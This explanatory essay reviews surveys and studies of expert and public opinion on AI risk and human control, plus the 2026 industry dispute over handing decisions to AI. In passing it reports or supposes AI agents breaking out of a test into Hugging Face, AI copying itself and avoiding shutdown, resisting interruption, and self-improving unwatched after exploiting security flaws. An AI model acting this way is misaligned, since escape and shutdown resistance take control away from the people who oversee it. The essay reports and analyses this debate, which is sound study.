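The UCL survey's best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 researchers who answered, 3.4% named existential risk. It ranked sixteenth, behind concerns such as malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%).

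AI Impacts seemed to find the opposite. It asked every respondent how likely an extremely bad long-run outcome would be if machines came to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also gave each of them one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random:

| Outcome | Respondents | Median answer | Gave it at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad in the long run (e.g. human extinction), assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
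| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Hardly any researchers mention extinction in one survey, but about half of those in the other think there is at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome.

The two results are compatible, because UCL asked about priority and AI Impacts asked about likelihood. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about the fake videos that are certain to appear before the next election.

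AI Impacts' own data fit this explanation. In the same survey that produced the alarming probabilities, AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six percent said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh for extreme concern.

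Respondents made the same distinction when AI Impacts described a problem Stuart Russell had raised, that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for instead of what you want. Fifty-four percent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further and call the 3% a corrective to the focus on long-term risks. The figure does correct the claim that most AI researchers worry a great deal about extinction, but it doesn't show whether they think extinction is unlikely, because nobody asked them that.

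The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. A researcher coded them by hand, giving each up to three of the 51 categories. Existential risk was one category, but so were alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI such as superintelligence (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). If no answer fell into two of these, they add up to

3.4% + 4.0% + 2.0% + 1.0% = 10.4%,

about the same as malicious use, the most common worry. If the answers overlapped completely, the total would be only 4%. The true figure is somewhere in between, and it is a better guide than the 3% to how many researchers worry most about advanced AI and control over it. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, who did most of the coding, also points out that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" and that more people worried about control.

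Some respondents clearly saw AI as a tool. One called it "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands", and another wasn't worried at all because "it's just a software". A third respondent dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence and worried about what armies and greedy companies would do with much less intelligent AI. Nearly a quarter of all answers mentioned misuse, malicious use, overuse or uncritical use. But "misuse" is vague, and few respondents explained who would misuse AI or how.

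AI Impacts came closest to asking about the agent view when it asked researchers how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median researcher gave ten of the traits at least an even chance, but thought the eleventh, taking actions to attain power, less likely than not. Opinions on this trait varied widely, and a system could seek power because its owner told it to, so the result is only a hint that most researchers didn't fully share the agent view in 2023.

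### How firm is the 5%?

The median estimate of the probability of human extinction was 10% for loss of control of AI and 5% for AI in general. This is puzzling because losing control is only one way AI could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together.

The two medians, 10% and 5%, make the answers look further apart than they are. A different group answered each question, and 51% of one group and 47% of the other gave at least 10%. That 4-point gap is within the margin of error of about 5 points. One median is twice the other because people like round numbers. When slightly fewer than half of a group answer 10% or more, the median falls to the next popular answer, which is 5%. The medians are therefore too coarse to show whether researchers consider loss of control the main route to disaster.

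Wording had a much larger effect on other forecasts in the survey. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and they gave a 50% chance by 2047. Asked when machines could do every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The answers are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation consists of tasks.

Another study found an even bigger effect among college graduates. Their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI were almost a million times lower when they read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a researcher whose real estimate was one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also notes that people who had thought a lot about the subject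 gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who hadn't.

Her reply is a convincing argument against the idea that 5% means "practically never", but it doesn't make 5% a precise estimate. The survey supports the conclusion that a large share of AI researchers in 2023 didn't regard the danger as negligible.

### What each team holds against the other's survey

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also argue that asking for the probability of extinction excludes other ways of seeing risk, and that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

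This criticism is partly unfair, since AI Impacts did ask about misinformation, inequality and bias, and half of the respondents saw these everyday scenarios before any question mentioned extinction. The point about forecasting is stronger, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at predicting politics or economics decades ahead. AI Impacts itself warns that its respondents are not forecasting experts.

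Other researchers made similar complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

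Dietterich's objection applies to the first question in the table but not to the other three, which ask about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems" without that assumption. The medians for those three were as high or higher, so the assumption can't explain the 5%. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, because two researchers who both write 5% may have different disasters in mind, and some may be thinking of permanent disempowerment instead of extinction.

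Critics also object that some of the survey's funders support effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on the dangers of AI. Grace answers that funding for such work was easy to find, so there was little reason to please any funder, and that much of the money went to paying respondents.

A more likely source of bias is that worried researchers may have been more eager to respond. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying participants. The best evidence that this worked comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out the survey, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

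Grace has her own complaints about the UCL survey. She says that its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for hers, and that the team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys and didn't report trying to measure whether non-respondents differed from respondents.

The two response rates count different things. AI Impacts' 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question, while UCL's 4% includes only the surveys that UCL kept. Counting only people who reached the end, the rates were 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for UCL. AI Impacts' rate was still much higher, but about two and a half times UCL's rather than nearly four times. She also complained that UCL wasn't open about whom it had surveyed, but that was about the 2025 report. The 2026 paper describes the selection in detail.

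She is right about non-respondents. AI Impacts looked up details such as gender and place of study for many people who hadn't answered, and found, for example, that women were about a third less likely than average to take part. The UCL paper acknowledges that its respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative, but it doesn't include a similar check.

Even so, only an implausibly large bias could reverse UCL's main result. For existential risk to be the greatest worry of 20% of AI researchers, those researchers would have to have been about one-seventh as likely as their colleagues to answer the survey.

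### Hope and fear in the same person

The Pew Research Center also surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 adults in the US in 2024, and published the results in 2025. *Most Americans think AI won’t improve their lives, survey says* reports that 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. Only 24% of the public thought AI would be good for them personally, while nearly half expected it to harm them.

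Experts earn their living from AI, so they have more to gain from it than most people, and a gap on this question isn't surprising. Despite the experts' optimism, Pew found that both they and the public wanted more regulation, according to O'Donovan and colleagues.

A question that asks whether someone is more concerned or more excited can't identify people who are very much both. Bao and colleagues (2025) looked for them with latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with a sample of the public, with these results:

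| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists saw AI as both very promising and very risky. Similarly, 68% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

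Bao and colleagues sorted people, whereas Field sorted statements, so the Bao study comes closer to testing whether experts fall into camps. Ambivalent scientists don't fit easily into an optimistic or a pessimistic camp. But the method divides people into groups even if their opinions vary smoothly, so the borders between the five groups may be arbitrary. The groups also describe views of AI's social impact in general, not views about human control.

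### Machines that feel

Pauketat and colleagues found in experiments that people tend to assume a machine with feelings would also govern itself, although goals and feelings are separate matters. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults how likely it was that AI could experience the world from its own point of view, for example by seeing or feeling pain (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025).

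The median researcher put the chance of AI having an inner life at 1% for the AI of the time, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. Researchers were more open to the possibility in the long run, giving a median chance of 10% that it will never happen, compared with 25% among the public.

The public and researchers disagreed more about what to do. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with only 17% of researchers. 59% of the public and 46% of researchers thought such AI would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience. The public seems to treat feelings as a warning sign, though we can't tell from the question whether people fear that such an AI would resist them or, for example, that it would manipulate lonely users.

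### Who will be in control in 2035?

In the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts from business, government, universities and activism whether, by 2035, machines would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions that matter in their lives. Of the 540 respondents, 56% said no and 44% said yes (Anderson and Rainie, 2023, *The Future of Human Agency*).

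The 540 weren't a random sample, and the question offered just two answers, although many respondents expected some of both.

The 56% who said no should not be counted as supporting the agent view, because none of their most common reasons requires a machine with its own goals. Those reasons were that companies and governments have little incentive to give users control, that people prefer convenience, and that the systems are too complicated for most users. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University wrote that in 2035, as in 2022, society will be asking "which humans are in control". Paul Jones of the University of North Carolina observed that people can change a search engine's default settings but rarely do.

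Those who said yes mostly expected customers to demand control and governments to pass laws. Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted that systems without proper human oversight would be shut down. So the two sides disagreed mainly about whether markets and governments work, and both could hold the tool view.

### Where opinion stands in 2026

No large survey appears to have asked AI researchers about human control in late 2025 or 2026. The UCL paper came out in March 2026, but its responses are from June and July 2024. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but doesn't appear to have published the results. The most recent evidence on control is therefore the 25 interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger held in late summer 2025, which are too few to give meaningful percentages.

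*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) provides newer evidence on how fast experts expect AI to improve. It describes a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and other experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. So the public may feel it has seven more years to prepare than the experts do.

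In an earlier survey, the panel's experts predicted, on average, that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid AI progress was the closest to reality. The corrected wording in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* makes this meaning clear. The figure is easy to misquote as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 23% if they expect some of their colleagues to disagree.

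Some of the spring forecasts may already have underestimated AI progress. The experts' median forecast was that AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. By November 2026, METR was reporting that public models complete new, harder tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. A 50% success rate is a looser standard than 80%, so this doesn't prove the experts wrong, but it makes even opinions from April look dated.

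King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported in May that seven in ten members of the British public were worried about AI's effects on the economy and one in five thought it would create civil unrest. Six in ten expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates.

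## Why optimists and pessimists about AI disagree

Surveys show how much people disagree about AI, but rarely why. Two research teams have looked for the reasons. One had optimists and pessimists argue with each other for eight weeks, and the other used language models to analyze what guests said on a podcast.

Both teams concluded that the two sides disagree mainly about how the world works and what will happen, and much less about values. But in November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly over whether people should ever hand decisions to AI, a question that is harder to separate from values.

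### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI, in which people with opposing views worked together to find out exactly where they disagreed. It recruited 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 risk sceptics, who thought this very unlikely.

The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so their forecasts aren't evidence of what experts in general think. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants, all of whom were specialists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and only two were specialists. The groups therefore differed in background as well as opinion, which makes it hard to tell why they reasoned differently.

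Participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. These were the groups' median answers:

| Question | Risk sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that by 2100 AI exceeds human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant areas | 90% | 88% |
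| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force in events | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median fell by a fifth, but this is weak evidence of progress. With only 11 forecasts, one or two people can move the median, and many participants didn't credit the project's arguments for their changes. At the end, the concerned group's median was still about 167 times the sceptics'.

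Misunderstanding probably explains little of the disagreement, since the institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader who commented on the results noticed that the concerned group began its own summary with the point that survival requires many things to go right, and the sceptics left this out when they summarised that group's position.

Other adversarial collaborations have not changed many minds either. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, the version of the AI study published in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025, has "the limits of adversarial collaboration" in its subtitle. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.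 Some of those scholars had run studies together to test their theories, but nobody can run an experiment to test predictions about 2100.

### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about a bigger question. In this project, a crux usually had to be answerable by 2030.

Suppose Anna puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and Ben puts it at 2%. They ask whether independent testers will find, by 2030, an AI that can copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown. Anna thinks this 80% likely, and Ben thinks it 20% likely. They then write down what they would believe in each case:

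| | Anna | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| If testers find such an AI | 22% | 6% | 16 points |
| If they don't | 12% | 1% | 11 points |

Anna's numbers are consistent, because her two later estimates average out to her present one:

0.8 × 22% + 0.2 × 12% = 20%.

If we treat the two answers as equally likely, the expected gap is 13.5 points, a quarter smaller than the current 18. The gap shrinks on average only because Anna and Ben expect different answers. If they gave the discovery the same probability, the answer could widen or narrow the gap, but the expected gap would stay at 18 points.

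None of the real questions came close to closing a quarter of the gap between the median pair of participants, which was 22.7 percentage points. One of the best would close about 5% of it, or 1.2 points. The institute had hoped for better, but points out that there is probably no single question that would settle the matter for people who disagree this much, because if there were, they would already disagree less.

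One of the strongest cruxes, similar to Anna and Ben's, was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said a real demonstration would shift their views, though theoretical arguments had mostly failed to persuade them. The concerned group would worry less if years went by without such a demonstration.

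Otherwise, the concerned group's best questions were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI. AI's economic effects and many advances in its abilities weren't strong cruxes for either group, though they get most of the news coverage.

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, so there was a real demonstration to consider. Nobody appears to have asked the institute's 11 sceptics whether it changed their forecasts, so the best available evidence is what other sceptics wrote.

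The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick has long criticised what he calls the "Skynet fallacy", the habit of imagining AI disasters as science fiction. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) granted that AI systems breaking out of their containers was plausible and already happening, but he still rejected the science-fiction scenarios. On the same day, Merchant (2026) wrote in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* that AI will not exterminate the human race and that what technology companies are doing is bad enough. In October, Archer and Suhendra (2026) denied the agent view outright in the title of their essay, *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, though they conceded in the subtitle that AIs "still pose risks".

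These three pieces of commentary show that someone can accept that the break-in happened and still be sceptical about extinction, but they are too few to show how sceptics in general reacted.

The break-in also doesn't quite match the crux, which was about AI that copies itself and avoids shutdown, so the institute's sceptics could keep their forecasts without contradicting themselves.

Whether their peers would change their minds was another highly informative question for both groups. If a few respected forecasters raised their estimates after July, others might follow, which is a good reason to survey them again before 2030.

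### Slow change and long arguments

The institute traced much of the disagreement to broader differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans drove large mammals to extinction on most continents.

The two groups agreed that very capable AI will probably arrive this century. But the median sceptic expected humans to remain the main force shaping events until 2450, 405 years later than the median concerned participant did. The sceptics seem to expect centuries in which AI outperforms people at nearly all economically valuable intellectual tasks but people still largely decide what happens.

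Some sceptics said that AI would also need physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many uncommon tasks would still require humans. The institute says it has only a preliminary explanation for the long delay.

The groups' median estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years are much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the other group. But this question covers a longer period than the one about 2100 and more outcomes, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being. We can't tell from the medians how much each difference narrowed the gap. Still, a sceptic who gives severe harm a 30% chance isn't very optimistic about the long run, and many sceptics considered even their small estimates of existential risk worryingly high.

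The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has five steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

A sceptic would stress that the argument's conclusion is much less likely to be true than any of its steps. But the same arithmetic can support the concerned group's position. If survival requires all five of a set of safeguards to hold, and each is 80% likely to hold if the earlier ones do, humanity has only a 33% chance of surviving. The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether disaster or survival requires many conditions to be met.

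Readers of the institute's post disagreed about how to interpret this. One suggested that pessimists need longer arguments because nobody has ever built AGI, so anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them. This reader thought it counts strongly against an argument if it fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record.

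That would be more convincing if forecasters had a record on questions like this one. Most of the project's short-term questions will have answers in 2030, but the institute leaves open how much getting those right should increase our trust in anyone's forecast for 2100.

### Taking arguments apart

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines arguments made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features interviews of two to three hours, many of them with AI researchers and executives. The revised paper of September 2026 covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

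Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then extracted the conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each step independently, and a third compared their outputs and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each.

The researchers distinguish five types of premise. The examples in this table are made up:

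| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was the case | People can cut the power to any data centre. |
| Forecast | What will be the case | By 2040, AI will run most power grids. |
| Causal | What leads to what | Rewarding AI for finishing tasks makes it resist interruption. |
| Definitional | What a term means | AI is under control only if people can stop it. |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Losing control of AI would be terrible. |

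Someone could combine all five claims into one argument for slowing AI down. An opponent might accept four of them and dispute only the causal one, and it would help both people to know that.

The models paired every optimistic conclusion about extinction with every pessimistic one and searched for claims that couldn't both be true. They also separated root disagreements from those that follow from them. If two café owners disagree about hiring staff because they disagree about whether a railway station will open nearby, their disagreement about the station is the root.

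### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One pair is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared on different episodes. LeCun concluded that people can manage the risk of catastrophe by developing AI gradually. He expected AI to become smarter step by step, so engineers could first build a system as smart as a cat and add safeguards as they went.

LeCun also argued that many developers will build AI at the same time, so good systems can fight any that go rogue. He thinks humans want to dominate because they are a social species, and that nobody has much reason to build that drive into a machine. He compared AI to turbojets, which engineers made safe by refining them for decades rather than by first finding a general theory of safety.

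Yampolskiy compared permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, arguing that a guarantee of safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more. His argument needs the premise that no complex software has ever done this, which he didn't state and the models added as implicit. He also argued that a system that can rewrite itself could store parts of its code elsewhere, and that humanity would get no second chance after an existential disaster.

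In the models' analysis, LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed on seven points, three of them fundamental. They made different forecasts about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. They also disagreed about whether good AIs can make failures recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures against new technologies applies to disasters of this kind. The other four disagreements, including whether turbojets or perpetual motion is the better analogy, followed from their different forecasts.

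Dividing the dispute into three roots makes it easier to follow, but one could reasonably count only two. LeCun disputes the premise that there is no second chance in both the causal and the factual root, so the two could be merged into a single question about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

The two conclusions may not contradict each other. A risk can be manageable although nobody can guarantee safety forever, as with air travel. Koçak and colleagues say that LeCun and Yampolskiy don't disagree about values, because both consider extinction unacceptable. But they could still differ over how large a chance of extinction is acceptable. LeCun seems content with good engineering, while Yampolskiy discusses a permanent guarantee. Choosing between these standards is partly a value judgement, and the analysis doesn't account for that.

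### What the disagreements are made of

On existential risk, the models compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. After removing pairs from the same speaker, they found a real disagreement in 7,526 pairs, or 82% of the rest. These are the average shares by type:

| Type | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
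| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. The two columns would match if guests had been equally likely to disagree about any kind of premise, but causal claims and forecasts account for two-thirds of the roots. Guests mentioned facts most often but disagreed about them far less than that frequency would suggest. Values also made up a smaller share of the roots than of the premises in the arguments.

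The researchers grouped the causal stories on each side. The most common pessimistic story, told by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Ten speakers on the optimistic side saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, whereas humans evolved.

Koçak and colleagues sum up the contrast as design versus emergence. In the design view, AI is an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control what it does, much as an engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear before building it. In the emergence view, AI is a process whose abilities and failures people can't fully foresee, much as a dog breeder can choose the parents without knowing how the puppies will behave.

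This contrast resembles the one between the tool and agent views, except that AI could surprise its makers without having goals of its own, and a designer could deliberately give it goals.

Technology leaders also disagree about how much control developers have. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in September 2026, some bristled at the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

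### How far to trust the percentages

The 7,526 pairs come from fewer than 200 conclusions, each of which appears in many pairs, so they provide less evidence than 7,526 independent pairs would. The researchers accounted for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions. Causal claims were still overrepresented by 6 to 17 percentage points and forecasts by 11 to 19, so repetition alone doesn't explain the pattern.

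A bigger limitation is that all the arguments come from one podcast. Its host chooses the guests, and its conversations tend towards science and technology, which favours causal claims and forecasts. A church discussion group or a trade union meeting might produce more value judgements. The study also compares guests who spoke up to eight years apart, so some may seem to disagree partly because AI changed in between.

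Koçak and colleagues analysed only the reasons guests gave, which may not be the reasons they hold their views. An executive who stands to gain from AI is unlikely to mention this as a reason. Guests also often took their values for granted. The models classed 42.5% of evaluative premises as implicit, meaning the speaker left them unstated and the models had to infer them.

Two doctoral students checked the arguments that models had extracted from 30 summaries of what guests had said. They accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, after a weaker result on an earlier version. That is encouraging, but the check covered extraction, and the percentages depend more on the later steps, in which models decided where two people disagree and what type of disagreement it is.

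For example, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that claims about existential risk are untestable and therefore not science. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a specific scenario in which an AI finds security flaws, reaches the internet and improves itself where nobody is watching. The models classed their disagreement about testability as factual, but it is about what should count as evidence. The institute's sceptics and concerned participants had much the same disagreement about long theoretical arguments.

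Pessimists on the podcast used slightly longer arguments than optimists, averaging 5.85 premises against 5.47. So the two sides may differ more in how much they trust long arguments than in how often they use them.

### Two kinds of sceptic

People who expect humans to keep control of AI often agree on little else. Risk sceptics can expect AI to become enormously capable and still doubt that it will cause a catastrophe, as the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics did. Capability sceptics doubt that AI will become that capable soon, if at all.

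Capability sceptics are often among AI's harshest critics. The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess and generate text, and Bender sees lumping them together as part of the marketing. *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) goes further and rejects the "untenable middle ground" of people who accept that AI does harm but defend its responsible use.

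Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) traces the debate about superintelligence to 1990s science fiction. That origin may explain why people picture AI as they do, but ideas from fiction can still be correct.

Critics of scepticism about AI's capabilities think it has political drawbacks. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the political left has convinced itself to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once, and so has left the debate about AI's future to the right.

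People who doubt AI's capabilities are hard to classify as optimists or pessimists in a poll. They might side with the pessimists when asked whether AI does more harm than good, but with the optimists when asked whether AI will escape human control.

The two kinds of sceptic should also respond to different evidence. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that, by November 2026, breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning had convinced AI insiders that superintelligence was imminent. Such breakthroughs count against capability scepticism, but a risk sceptic who already expects very capable AI can accept them without changing any forecast. By contrast, the July break-in matters more to whether people can control AI than to how close AGI is.

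### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a middle position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but nobody treats as a separate species. They think utopians and pessimists both mistakenly imagine AI as a highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent being.

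A technology can be "normal" and still important. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a restatement of the "normal" view, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change more slowly than technology, and that this will set the pace of the transformation.

Kapoor and colleagues chart positions in the debate by whether someone takes AI's potential to transform society seriously and whether they take the obstacles to that transformation seriously. Many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics take the potential seriously but not the obstacles, which is why those critics concentrate on slowing AI down. Defenders of the status quo see the obstacles clearly but want to keep existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues take both the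 potential and the obstacles seriously.

An enthusiast may say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and an opponent may reply that clinical trials take years anyway. Kapoor and colleagues, who use this example, agree with the opponent about the trials but then ask how to make drug testing faster without losing its benefits.

They also take seriously the idea that AI could speed up its own development by automating AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, so this part of their case could weaken quickly if those models do better.

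Their position on human control differs from both optimism and pessimism. They expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on every model being obedient. They see alignment as one defence among several, and think society most neglects resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, a hospital with good backups can keep treating patients after an attack, whether a criminal or a malfunctioning AI caused it.

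Institutions adopt technology slowly, which is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform medicine or law overnight. But this slowness offers less protection against systems that act without anyone's permission. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt them. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this objection by emphasising resilience, but institutions can be slow to build defences too.

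### Should people ever hand decisions to AI?

The two studies imply that values matter little in disputes about existential risk. The argument that began in November 2026 is a good test of this, because it was about whether people should give control to AI rather than whether AI would seize it.

On November 25, Mills reported for the news site Axios that rival executives were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic. Unnamed sources said some employees there had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

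That argument depends on a causal claim, that AI's decisions will lead to better outcomes, and a value judgment, that better outcomes matter more than deciding for ourselves. Someone can accept the first and reject the second. The governor of Maryland, Wes Moore, raised an objection that no safety statistics would answer when he cited the Book of Genesis and said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

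Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February 2026 that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the reply he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He argued that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

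Amodei distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He wrote that more autonomy for AI on such tasks would save many lives in some cases, but he also saw reasons to slow some uses to protect jobs and to limit how far AI may build its own successors unsupervised.

An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that it stood by its reporting and had covered Anthropic's response at length. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Amodei pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight, but he did not address his previous remarks on handing over decisions in his reply.

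The executives' stated positions are closer than they appear in headlines. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the phrase Anthropic's Dario Amodei used about governance. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with Amodei against the slogans. All of these companies sell competing products, and Anthropic had gone public the week before, so the reasons their leaders give may be partly aimed at customers, investors and politicians.

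Some of the dispute is about definitions. An AI that decides which patients a health service treats first is completing a task, but it is also making a political choice. Two people who both oppose government by AI could still disagree about whether to allow that system.

Optimists and pessimists also disagree because their forecasts differ. Dean Ball, who leads work on long-term strategy at OpenAI, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said in an October lecture that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In November he published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views are his own.

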